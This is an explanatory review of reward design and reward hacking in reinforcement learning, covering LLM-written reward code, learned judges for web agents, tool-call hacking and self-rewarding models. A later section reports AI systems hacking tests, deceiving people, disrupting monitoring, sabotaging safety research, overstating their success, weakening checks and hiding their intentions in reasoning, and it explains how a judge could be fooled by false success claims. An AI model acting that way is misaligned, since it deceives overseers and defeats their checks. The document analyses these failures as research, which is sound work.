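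The best driving reward also appears to contain a mistake. It is supposed to reward speeds between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, but the speed term is inverted in the printed program, so it gives about 0.24 at the ideal speed and about 1.76 outside the range. The total is capped at 1, so a car driving at 6 metres per second would receive the maximum reward at every step as long as it avoided a collision, however badly it steered. The printed program may differ from the one that ran, since the trained policy scored well on an automatic measure that includes speed.

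With a rating gap of 11 points, evaluators should prefer the human driver to REvolve's policy only about 52 per cent of the time. When Hazra and colleagues trained a new policy on the same reward in a simulation with heavier traffic, it lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed them all. They suspect that the part of the policy that processes images sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case a better reward would not have been enough.

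## The MiniGrid study: why generated reward code fails and what repairs it

Eureka, ICPL and REvolve generate many reward functions and keep the ones whose policies do best. This can work without anyone learning what was wrong with the others. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat reward design as debugging. They train a policy briefly on one reward function, look for known signs of failure and have the language model repair the code. (This is a different group from the one behind *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.) Their control experiments support a much narrower conclusion than their main results, which seem to strongly support this approach.

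### Environments and conditions

Nine of the 13 environments come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells, and it can turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, or open a door. The environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal. The other four environments use the physics simulator MuJoCo. Two have a robot arm that reaches for a target, and two have a robot that runs or hops.

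The researchers trained PPO policies under five conditions:

- the environment's own reward, without shaping
- one-shot reward code, which a language model wrote in a single attempt
- reward code that the model revised up to three times
- shaping rewards that the researchers wrote by hand
- random network distillation, a general method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote the code in the main experiments. Most results are averages over ten runs, each with its own reward function.

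The generated function receives the environment's reward, the agent's action and some facts about the situation, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It can also store information until the end of the episode (one attempt at the task), so it can give a bonus for the key once instead of at every step. One-time bonuses resemble potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee.

### Probe runs and warnings

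Each new reward function first has to run without errors on dummy inputs. PPO then trains a policy on it for a short probe run, which lasts 500 episodes in MiniGrid and 200 in MuJoCo. If the policy succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, the revisions stop. Otherwise a program applies three rules:

- **Reward hacking:** the mean reward per episode is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent.
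- **Shaping too weak:** the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 per cent.
- **Plateau:** after more than 1,000 episodes, the success rate is between 10 and 70 per cent and has improved by less than 5 percentage points.

Haiku then receives its old code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings. The prompt also contains a fixed list of three mistakes to avoid: giving a bonus at every step, confusing the numbers that stand for actions, and making bonuses too small. After the last revision, a policy trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid.

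The plateau rule needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never apply after a 500-episode probe run. Only the first two rules were active in the main MiniGrid experiments.

### Three ways to fail

Wang and colleagues describe reward flooding as one of the most damaging failures they observed. The code gives a small reward at every step, and these rewards add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing.

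One function for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for every forward step. This looks negligible next to a goal worth up to 1. But with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, an agent that kept moving forward would collect up to

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

A real agent also has to turn, which earns nothing. If three in four of its actions are forward steps, it collects about 1.5. If solving the task takes 30 actions, 20 of them forward steps, discounting reduces the goal reward to at most 0.75, and the forward steps add at most 0.36 before the episode ends. The total is at most 1.11, so walking in circles earns more than reaching the goal. The trained agent did walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

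The reward-hacking rule can detect this case because 25 forward steps are enough to bring the reward to 0.5. The Hungry Thirsty experiment showed that people make the same mistake.

The second common failure is misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions from 0 to 6, where 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward". Generated code sometimes treated these numbers as compass directions, so a bonus intended for movement could go to an agent turning on the spot. Other functions referred to information that the environment doesn't provide. Some of these mistakes cause a crash, after which the system can request new code, but a bonus for the wrong action runs without an error.

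When Wang and colleagues documented the full interface in the prompt, an automatic check found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in the accepted code. An incomplete prompt had therefore at least partly caused these failures. The check would presumably miss a valid number used with the wrong meaning.

The rarest failure was reward shaping too weak to guide the agent. It is also the hardest to identify, because the resulting policy looks much like one that fails because of poor optimisation. A second language model sorted the faulty functions by type, and its labels agreed with the researchers' in 71 per cent of cases. When it assigned one of the two common types, 32 of its 34 labels were correct.

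Flooding is misspecification, because the agent earns more reward for circling than for finishing. A weakly shaped reward may rank every behaviour correctly and still be hard to learn from. Flooding is fixed by reducing the reward given along the way and weak shaping by increasing it, so a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

### One repair, step by step

Wang and colleagues print the code from one DoorKey-8×8 run. Haiku's first function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, apparently only until the door was open. Holding the key indefinitely was worth up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.0, which is four times the bonus for opening the door. An agent that hadn't yet discovered the goal would do better to keep the door shut. The success rate after the probe run was 29 per cent.

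Haiku's first revision removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before. The success rate rose to 67 per cent. The second revision raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and rewarded more exploration, and the success rate reached 78 per cent. The third replaced the exploration bonuses with a penalty after 60 steps without progress. A policy trained on this version for 3,000 episodes succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

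None of the three warnings applied in this example under the published thresholds, because every success rate was above 20 per cent and the probe runs were too short for the plateau rule. Haiku had only its old code, the two averages and the fixed list of mistakes to work from. That list begins with a warning against per-step bonuses.

### Gains and losses

The table shows the average success rates over the last 100 training episodes in seven of the nine MiniGrid environments.

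| Environment | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

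Revision helped most in DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the task has clear stages and the reward code can detect when the agent completes them. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, and in FourRooms, where it must find its way through several rooms, generated rewards did worse than no shaping, and revising them recovered only part of the loss. No reward made a difference in BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent must move a ball out of the way before it can use the key.

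One-shot code had an average success rate of 58.3 per cent in DoorKey-8×8, but a typical run was not close to that average. The standard deviation between runs was 47.3 points, close to the maximum possible with that average, so most runs must have succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever.

To find out whether the variation in results came from the reward code or from chance in training, the researchers trained policies on five generated functions with five random seeds each. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variance (95 per cent interval from 66 to 100 per cent). A bad result there usually means a bad reward function, so training again on the same code is unlikely to help. The estimate for KeyCorridor was 50 per cent, but its interval, from 0 to 90 per cent, is too wide for the estimate to be very informative.

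### What the controls found

The revised condition used up to 4,500 training episodes instead of the one-shot condition's 3,000, gave Haiku more attempts, and supplied the list of known mistakes as well as the warnings. Extra training did not explain the difference in DoorKey-8×8, where success after 4,500 episodes was 4.7 per cent without shaping and 57.9 per cent with one-shot code. In KeyCorridor, longer training raised the one-shot result to 54.8 per cent, still well below 86.7 per cent.

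Wang and colleagues then varied the feedback:

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with success rate and mean reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings (the full procedure) | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three first drafts, without revision | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Bare numbers were of little use in KeyCorridor, where the result was lower than for one-shot code. Adding the fixed list raised the result by 59 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The further gains from the warnings could easily be due to chance in both environments. In DoorKey-8×8, nearly all of the 10-point gain comes from one of the ten runs, which had a success rate of 1 per cent without warnings and 100 per cent with them. The other nine runs averaged about 97 per cent in both conditions.

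The rules can also do harm. When the researchers removed the reward-hacking rule, the success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent in a test with three seeds, which they attribute to false alarms. An agent that has learned to pick up the key and open the door, but has not yet found the goal, earns 0.6 (0.3 for each action) with a success rate of zero. This triggers the same warning as walking in circles, although the reward may be working as intended and the agent may only need more time.

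But this test used only three seeds. Removing the plateau rule lowered KeyCorridor's success rate from 71 to 18 per cent, even though that rule could never have applied. This 53-point drop must be due to chance differences between the runs, and it is larger than the 29-point gain from removing the reward-hacking rule. Other small reruns of the full procedure in KeyCorridor averaged 55, 53 and 40 per cent, well below the 86.7 per cent in the main results.

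### Matched prompts on three models

In the most careful test, all conditions had the same detailed prompt from the start, with the complete interface and general advice about known mistakes. Each pair of runs shared a random seed, and one policy trained on the first draft of the reward code while the other trained on a revision of that draft. Wang and colleagues ran ten pairs per row, using Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger model Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

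| Model | Environment | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. This is weak evidence against revision, because the test had little power to detect an effect. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four runs and left six unchanged. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With only four differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125, and correcting for six comparisons raises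 it to 0.75, so the test could not have found a significant effect.

Haiku's first drafts were about 21 points better in both environments than its one-shot code in the main experiment. This estimate is imprecise because the two experiments used separate drafts. Still, much of the apparent effect of debugging may come from telling the model about common mistakes before it starts.

It is also unclear whether diagnosis works better than a small search. The researchers tried a procedure closer to Eureka's, in which Haiku wrote two functions and then revised the better one twice without any warnings. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, this search averaged 98.4 per cent in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 per cent in KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for the diagnostic procedure. These differences were not significant either.

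The experiments support the claims that a single draft from a basic prompt is unreliable in these two environments and that a list of known mistakes helps. They also show that the full procedure beats such a draft. They don't establish that the automatic warnings add anything, or that revising one reward is better than choosing among several.

### A warning that always fires

All of the MiniGrid repairs relied on a success signal from the environment. The two MuJoCo tasks, with running and hopping robots, have only a reward that rises with speed and other qualities, so the first version of the experiment recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. The mean reward per episode could still be around 2,000, so the reward-hacking warning appeared after every probe run. In response, Haiku repeatedly removed working parts of the reward.

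For Hopper, the one-legged robot, longer training on the unmodified reward helped more than revising the reward. Policies trained on revised rewards earned an average of 525 points on the environment's own scale, compared with 882 for training on the unmodified reward for the same total number of episodes.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with warnings about falling or stagnating reward during the probe run. This stopped the false alarms but brought no clear improvement. The warnings also cannot detect reward hacking when it makes the reward rise steadily.

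### Checking the ranking before training

Probe runs reveal a bad reward only after a policy has trained on it. CARD, a reward-design system that Wang and colleagues list among related work, adds a check that takes less compute. It runs new reward code on recorded rollouts and tests whether better rollouts receive more reward than worse ones. If they don't, the language model gets this result as feedback and rewrites the code before any new training.

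The check would catch the function that gave 0.02 per forward step, because a recording of an agent circling for 200 forward steps would receive 4 points, while a successful run with 20 forward steps would receive at most 1.4. The check automates the test on known good behaviour from the start of this report.

Such a check needs at least one good rollout to compare with the bad ones. In BlockedUnlockPickup, where hardly any policy succeeded, somebody would have to supply one. The check also covers only behaviour that has already occurred. If no recording shows an agent circling, code that rewards circling can pass, and the next policy may learn to circle. Code that ranks every recording correctly may also be too hard to learn from, so the check can reduce the number of training runs but not eliminate them.

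### Success, accuracy and safety

A success rate shows how often one policy succeeded, not how accurate its reward was. It also doesn't show whether the policy is safe, since a robot can complete its task while damaging something that neither the reward nor the success test measures.

In a course project, two Stanford University students measured all three on a simulated Fetch robot arm. They compared reward code that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt with code revised over several rounds in the style of Eureka. They estimated accuracy by correlating an episode's total reward with whether the episode succeeded. For safety, they counted "jerk violations", their term for arm actions that were too large or changed too abruptly. The project wasn't peer reviewed, covered only two tasks, and doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

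In FetchSlide, the arm has to push an object so that it slides to a target. The first reward was minus the object's distance from the target, with a small penalty for large actions and no bonus for success, so a near miss earned almost as much as a hit. After the reward was revised, its correlation with success rose from 0.28 to 0.87, and the arm's success rate rose from 14 to 64 per cent. But jerk violations also increased, from 8.8 to 14.3 per cent.

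The measures diverged more clearly in PickAndPlace, where the arm has to grasp an object and carry it. The table shows the results when the students added different safeguards.

| Training | Success | Reward–success correlation | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reward | 52% | 0.96 | 24.4% |
| With KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 57.5% |
| With penalties for rough movement | 3% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

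The KL penalty kept the policy close to one trained on success alone. It almost doubled the success rate, but the arm moved far more abruptly. Someone who looked only at success would have chosen this policy, although the students had asked readers to think of the object as fragile. With the penalties for rough movement, the arm moved smoothly but almost never picked up the object, even though the correlation was nearly perfect.

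That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on only three successes, because the success rate was 3 per cent in 100 test episodes. It also depends on the policy, because it uses only episodes that the policy produced. A reward can have a high correlation simply because the policy hasn't yet found the behaviour that the reward overrates.

Even a correct success test can leave out part of the instruction. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package, stands behind it and pushes it to a target while maintaining contact. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

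The paper's own system, RDA, divides the instruction into steps such as "stand behind the package". Given several rollouts, a vision-language model scores each step from 0 to 1 and generates an explanation of the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the steps and the reward code. If the robot throws the package, for example, the revised steps can specify a gentle push and contact with both hands. With this method, two policies with the same success rate can receive different feedback.

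Lee and colleagues report that RDA followed instructions much better than Eureka on the humanoid tasks, although its success rate was lower on some of them. But they measured instruction following with a vision-language model, and RDA also uses one to help choose the reward. If both models miss the same fault, such as excessive force on the package, both scores will be too high.

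## Web and coding agents trained by a learned judge of success

Reward code for a simulated robot can read the positions of objects from the simulator, and often whether the task is finished, but most websites don't provide this kind of information. A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling, for example to find a shop's best-selling products or to buy a pair of shoes. Developers can write a check for a single task, such as comparing the agent's answer with a stored one, but not for every request that people might make. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents that work from screenshots, therefore uses a language model to judge whether each run succeeded.

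A judge is a model whose verdict on whether the agent succeeded serves as the reward. It can grade any task that can be described in words, including tasks the training system has just generated, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

### WebRL

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained open language models on WebArena, a test environment with five websites: a map, a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop and the shop's management system. Only about 1,000 instructions with example solutions existed for these sites, too few to train a strong agent. The solutions average about ten steps, so an untrained agent rarely earns any reward.

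Each model first learned to imitate human demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning in phases. Each phase used new tasks based on instructions the model had failed in the previous one. A second network, the critic, estimated the model's chance of success on each new task. The system kept only tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75, so the model practised mostly on tasks it could complete some of the time. People also removed any tasks that were clearly unreasonable or impossible.

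The judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Qi and colleagues call an outcome reward model. It learned from tasks that had written checks. The researchers reworded these tasks, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checks to match. WebRL agents and agents from some other methods attempted the tasks, the checks labelled each run as a success or failure, and the judge learned to predict the labels. In effect, the judge extends the written checks to tasks that have none, and it can inherit their faults.

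For each run, the judge receives the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and the HTML of only the last page, because web pages are long. The reward is 1 if the judge gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO", and 0 otherwise. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar judge, which also receives the action history and the final state of the screen.

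A verdict on the whole run has to be turned into a signal for each step. Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of the chance of success from state s, and r the judge's verdict. For any step before the last, from s to s′, the training signal is

A = ½(V(s′) − V(s)) + ½(r − V(s)).

Suppose a click raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5. If the judge later answers YES, A is 0.05 + 0.30, or 0.35. If it answers NO, A is 0.05 − 0.20, or −0.15. Training aims to make the click exp(A/β) times as likely as in the previous phase, where a larger β keeps the policy's changes smaller. With β = 1, the target is 1.42 times as likely after a YES and 0.86 times after a NO. A wrong verdict can therefore make a good step less likely or a bad one more likely.

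A wrong YES can also have lasting effects. The system stores accepted runs and trains on them again in later phases, provided the current policy assigns their actions neither too high nor too low a probability. It also treats the failed instruction as solved, so it doesn't generate new practice tasks from it. β penalises distance from the previous phase's policy, so it limits how far the policy moves in each phase but not in total.

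The table shows success rates on 165 test tasks. DigiRL is an earlier reinforcement learning method that trains on a fixed set of tasks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this environment | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Imitation only | 20.6% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% | – |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

These scores come from written checks rather than the judge, so an agent could not have raised them just by exploiting the judge's errors. They are good evidence that training with an imperfect judge can produce useful behaviour. Qi and colleagues also tested versions without the stored runs, the cautious policy update or the changing tasks, and all of these did worse. They did not vary the judge in these tests, so it is unclear how much its errors reduced performance.

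### From judge errors to misspecification

WebRL's judge agreed with the written checks on 80.8 per cent of runs on the test tasks. On 100 other runs, labelled by people, its accuracy was 79.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-4 models scored between 70 and 74 per cent in the same two tests. *Weblica* used a later model, GPT-4o, and gave it screenshots as well as the agent's actions. That model's verdicts agreed with human evaluations in 88 per cent of cases, but the tasks were different, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was better.

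Overall accuracy can also mislead when most runs fail. If an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a judge that always answers NO is right 80 per cent of the time, but no agent could learn from it.

A more useful figure is the share of rewarded runs that really succeeded. Suppose 20 per cent of runs succeed, and the judge accepts 85 per cent of the successes and 15 per cent of the failures. It then correctly accepts 17 per cent of all runs (0.20 × 0.85) and wrongly accepts 12 per cent (0.80 × 0.15), so only about 59 per cent of the rewarded runs (0.17/0.29) are real successes. If the agent's success rate rises to 42 per cent and the judge's error rates stay the same, that share rises to about 80 per cent.

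False rewards alone do not make the reward misspecified. If the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often, a policy with success rate s earns an average reward of

0.85s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.15 + 0.7s.

This rises with s, so the reward still ranks policies correctly. The errors add noise and slow down learning, but more training can overcome them.

The ranking can be wrong if the judge accepts some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose it accepts 60 per cent of runs in which the agent stops at a page that looks right and claims to be finished. A policy that always does this receives an average reward of 0.60 and never succeeds, while an honest policy that succeeds 42 per cent of the time receives 0.44. The honest policy would need a success rate above 64 per cent to receive more, so false claims have the largest advantage on tasks that are hard for the agent.

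A test of the judge could easily miss this, because the trick may be rare until training makes it common. The same is true of reward models trained on human comparisons.

Qi and colleagues describe a case where this error is possible. When a search for a pharmacy within a 20-minute walk of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) didn't return the desired result, the trained agent learned to search for "Pharmacy near CMU" instead. This is a sensible recovery if the agent then checks the walking distance. If it doesn't, the judge may still accept the run because the final page shows pharmacies near the university.

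Written checks make mistakes too. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents based on four language models, across five benchmarks. Experts reviewed every run for success, side effects and needless repetition. The written checks tended to report fewer successes than the experts did. If the same is true of the checks that labelled WebRL's training runs, its judge will have learned to reject some successful runs. So when a judge and a written check disagree, the judge is not always wrong.

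Side effects are a separate problem for judges. An agent might buy the right shoes but also change the customer's delivery address, and a judge that reads only the last page and a list of actions could easily miss this.

### ARMAP

WebRL's judge depended on written checks for its training data. In *ARMAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model without such checks or human labels. They argue that evaluating a run is usually easier than producing a good one, so a reward model should be easier to learn than a policy.

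A language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, proposes a task and attempts it. The attempt often fails, so the model rewrites the task to match what the run did. For example, if the model was meant to buy a red lamp and bought a blue one, the run becomes a successful example of buying a blue lamp. The model then changes some of the actions to produce a run that fails the rewritten task. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters learns to score the successful run above the failed one, using the same kind of loss as reward models trained on human comparisons. Chen and colleagues made 2,436 such pairs for WebShop, a simulated online shop.

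Nobody has to check that the labels are right. One printed example comes from ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simple experiments. The task is to focus on a jug in a greenhouse and then move it to a box in the kitchen, but the run labelled as correct ends before the jug is moved. The printed version may be shortened. If it isn't, the pair still ranks the runs correctly, because the other run doesn't find the jug, but the reward model learns nothing from the pair about moving the jug to the box.

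ARMAP uses the reward model to pick the best of several runs by the agent or to guide a search through possible actions, not to train the agent. On WebShop, where the score measures how well the purchase matches the request, single runs by the 70-billion-parameter agent averaged 52.0. Picking the best of up to ten runs raised this to 62.0, and tree search raised it to 66.8. On ScienceWorld, an agent with 3.8 billion parameters scored 20.0 when the small reward model picked the run and 16.0 when the much larger Llama model was prompted to pick it. The small model had therefore learned something useful from the synthetic pairs.

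Picking the best of ten runs puts little optimization pressure on the reward model. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 1.4, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The results are therefore little evidence of how accurate this reward model would remain in training.

The reward model's most common known error was to overlook a condition when the request contained several, so an agent trained on its uncorrected scores could learn to skip the conditions it tends to overlook. In one case, the reward model accounted for price and size but ignored a requirement about fluoride, which appeared only in the product description. In another, it gave more weight to a window shade's colour than to its size. Chen and colleagues suggest adding more complex requests to the training data and having a language model correct the scores.

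### Tool-call hacking

A judge can be right about the answer and still reward the wrong way of reaching it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied this in agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources. (This is a different group from the one behind Eureka.) Developers usually train such agents with the reward

R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer,

where the first term rewards correctly formatted reasoning and tool calls, the second rewards a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them.

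Neither term of the reward depends on whether the agent used what it found. The agent can call a search tool, ignore the results, answer from memory and still get full reward. People want the answer to rest on evidence because a language model's memory may be wrong or out of date. Ma and colleagues call this failure tool-call hacking. They use the name only for tools that retrieve information, since the contribution of a calculator or a program is easier to see.

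Ma and colleagues looked for two signs of reward hacking in DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with this kind of reward. When they retrained it with access to more sources, 94.6 per cent of its tool calls were web searches and 3.2 per cent opened the pages it found. This alone is weak evidence of hacking, because search results often include enough text to answer a question. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and carried on. They report seeing this consistently, but give only one example and no rate.

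Their repair makes the use of evidence part of the reward. Every retrieved passage gets an identifier. After each tool call, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relied on. Its reward is the average of three parts:

- a citation score, which is +1 for a step with valid, consistent citations and −1 otherwise
- an evidence score, which measures whether the agent's verdict changes when the evidence does
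- an answer score, which at first mainly reflects whether the cited passages support the answer and later mainly reflects whether the answer is correct.

The system computes the evidence score by replacing cited passages with irrelevant text and measuring the drop in the agent's probability of calling the results helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. If the agent originally called the results unhelpful, the system instead inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability.

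The table compares the two methods on seven sets of questions. The averages are calculated from the published scores. The judge score is a language model's rating of an answer, and F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

| Agent | Average judge score | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher with more sources | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4 | 57.2 |

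DeepResearcher did slightly worse with more sources, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use used them well. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the Proof-of-Use agent less. On one set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9 when such a tool was added, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

A language model's ratings were also part of the training reward, so some of the gain in judge score may come from learning what such a model rates highly. F1 also rose, though by less, which suggests that the answers did improve. But both scores measure hacking only indirectly. Ma and colleagues report, again in a single printed example, that their own agent marked the corrupted search result as unhelpful and turned to another tool.

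The new reward also has gaps. In the main experiments, the evidence score tests only one step per run, and it measures a change in the agent's verdict on the evidence, not in its answer. An agent could therefore learn to give the right verdict and still answer from memory. The only safeguard against this is another language model, which checks that the cited passages support the answer.

### Whether hacking spreads to other conduct

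An agent that learns to exploit one reward may also start to behave badly elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding tasks with tests that the model could exploit. According to Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), learning to hack the reward drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitoring systems and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have missed the problem.

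Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, was a more successful remedy. The model may still learn to exploit the tests, but it is then following instructions. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and that later work found gaps in the method.

The rewards in this study, and in most of the cases Rogero reviews, came from written tests, not learned judges. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, however the system computes it, so agents should also learn to hack learned judges. It is less clear that this hacking would spread to other behaviour as it did in the study. If a judge misreads a page and accepts an honest failure, the agent has done nothing it could recognise as cheating. An agent that learns to falsely claim success is much closer to the model in the Anthropic study. The effect of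 inoculation prompting supports this distinction, since it suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model has been told that its behaviour is allowed.

Another result in the review applies more directly to judges. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model assumptions about what its users wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew during training. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader could do the same with a judge, without first finding the judge's errors by chance.

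The review also includes a case where the faulty reward was learned. OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on this reward learned to mention them. The error was harmless, but it spread when OpenAI used some of these models' answers to train new models that had never trained on the faulty reward.

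Cheating on coding tasks has become more elaborate. In June 2026, the coding software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, though its classifications can be wrong. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Rogero reports that for more than two months before a system crash in early July, OpenAI had been training models that were, without the company's knowledge, exploiting an internal system.

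Agents also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It considered nearly 2 per cent of the cases severe. Overstated success matters especially for learned judges, because a judge may take the agent's own account as evidence.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, but more capable models cheated less on the SpecBench benchmark. These studies use different tasks and definitions of cheating, so their rates are hard to compare.

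A second judge can help detect cheating by reading the agent's written reasoning. But when researchers at OpenAI made such a judge part of the training reward, models could learn to write reasoning that hid their intentions while they continued to cheat. A second judge kept out of the reward doesn't create this incentive, so it can remain a useful check on the first.

Alibaba's Qwen Team found that penalising specific signs of hacking during training reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In Rogero's account of their work, hacking becomes more common as coding agents begin to outperform the systems that check them. This limits the argument behind ARMAP that evaluating a run is easier than producing one. The argument seems right for shopping, where a judge can compare the product with the request. But to evaluate a large program, a judge may have to find faults that the agent missed or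 deliberately hid.

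## Language models that grade their own work

The judges that reward web agents are usually separate models, but a language model can also score its own answers and train on the scores, which takes little or no human judgement. This can work if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. But because the model is also the grader, training changes both, so the reward can rise because the answers get better or because the grader gives higher scores to answers of the same quality.

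### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and two small sets of examples. One contained 3,200 instructions with good human answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A language model wrote these grades, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. After training on both sets, the model went through two rounds of the following steps:

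1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scores each answer three times against a written rubric, and the system averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

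If a model gives four of its answers average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, training makes the 4.3 answer more likely relative to the 3.0 answer and does not use the other two. The new model then writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The rubric gives one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and complete, and showing expert quality. It has no separate point for being correct, so a fluent answer with a factual error could still score well.

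| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

At the time, the final win rate was higher than that of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed with GPT-4 that later models were better. But scores on maths and factual questions fell slightly. The researchers had expected little change because their training data had little to do with these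 skills. A rubric without a point for correctness may also have contributed.

The model's grading seems to have improved along with its answers, since its grades agreed with people's more often. But that agreement was measured on answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model graded its own. The loop also had outside help from Claude 2, which compared successive versions of the model during training to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues say they don't yet know whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

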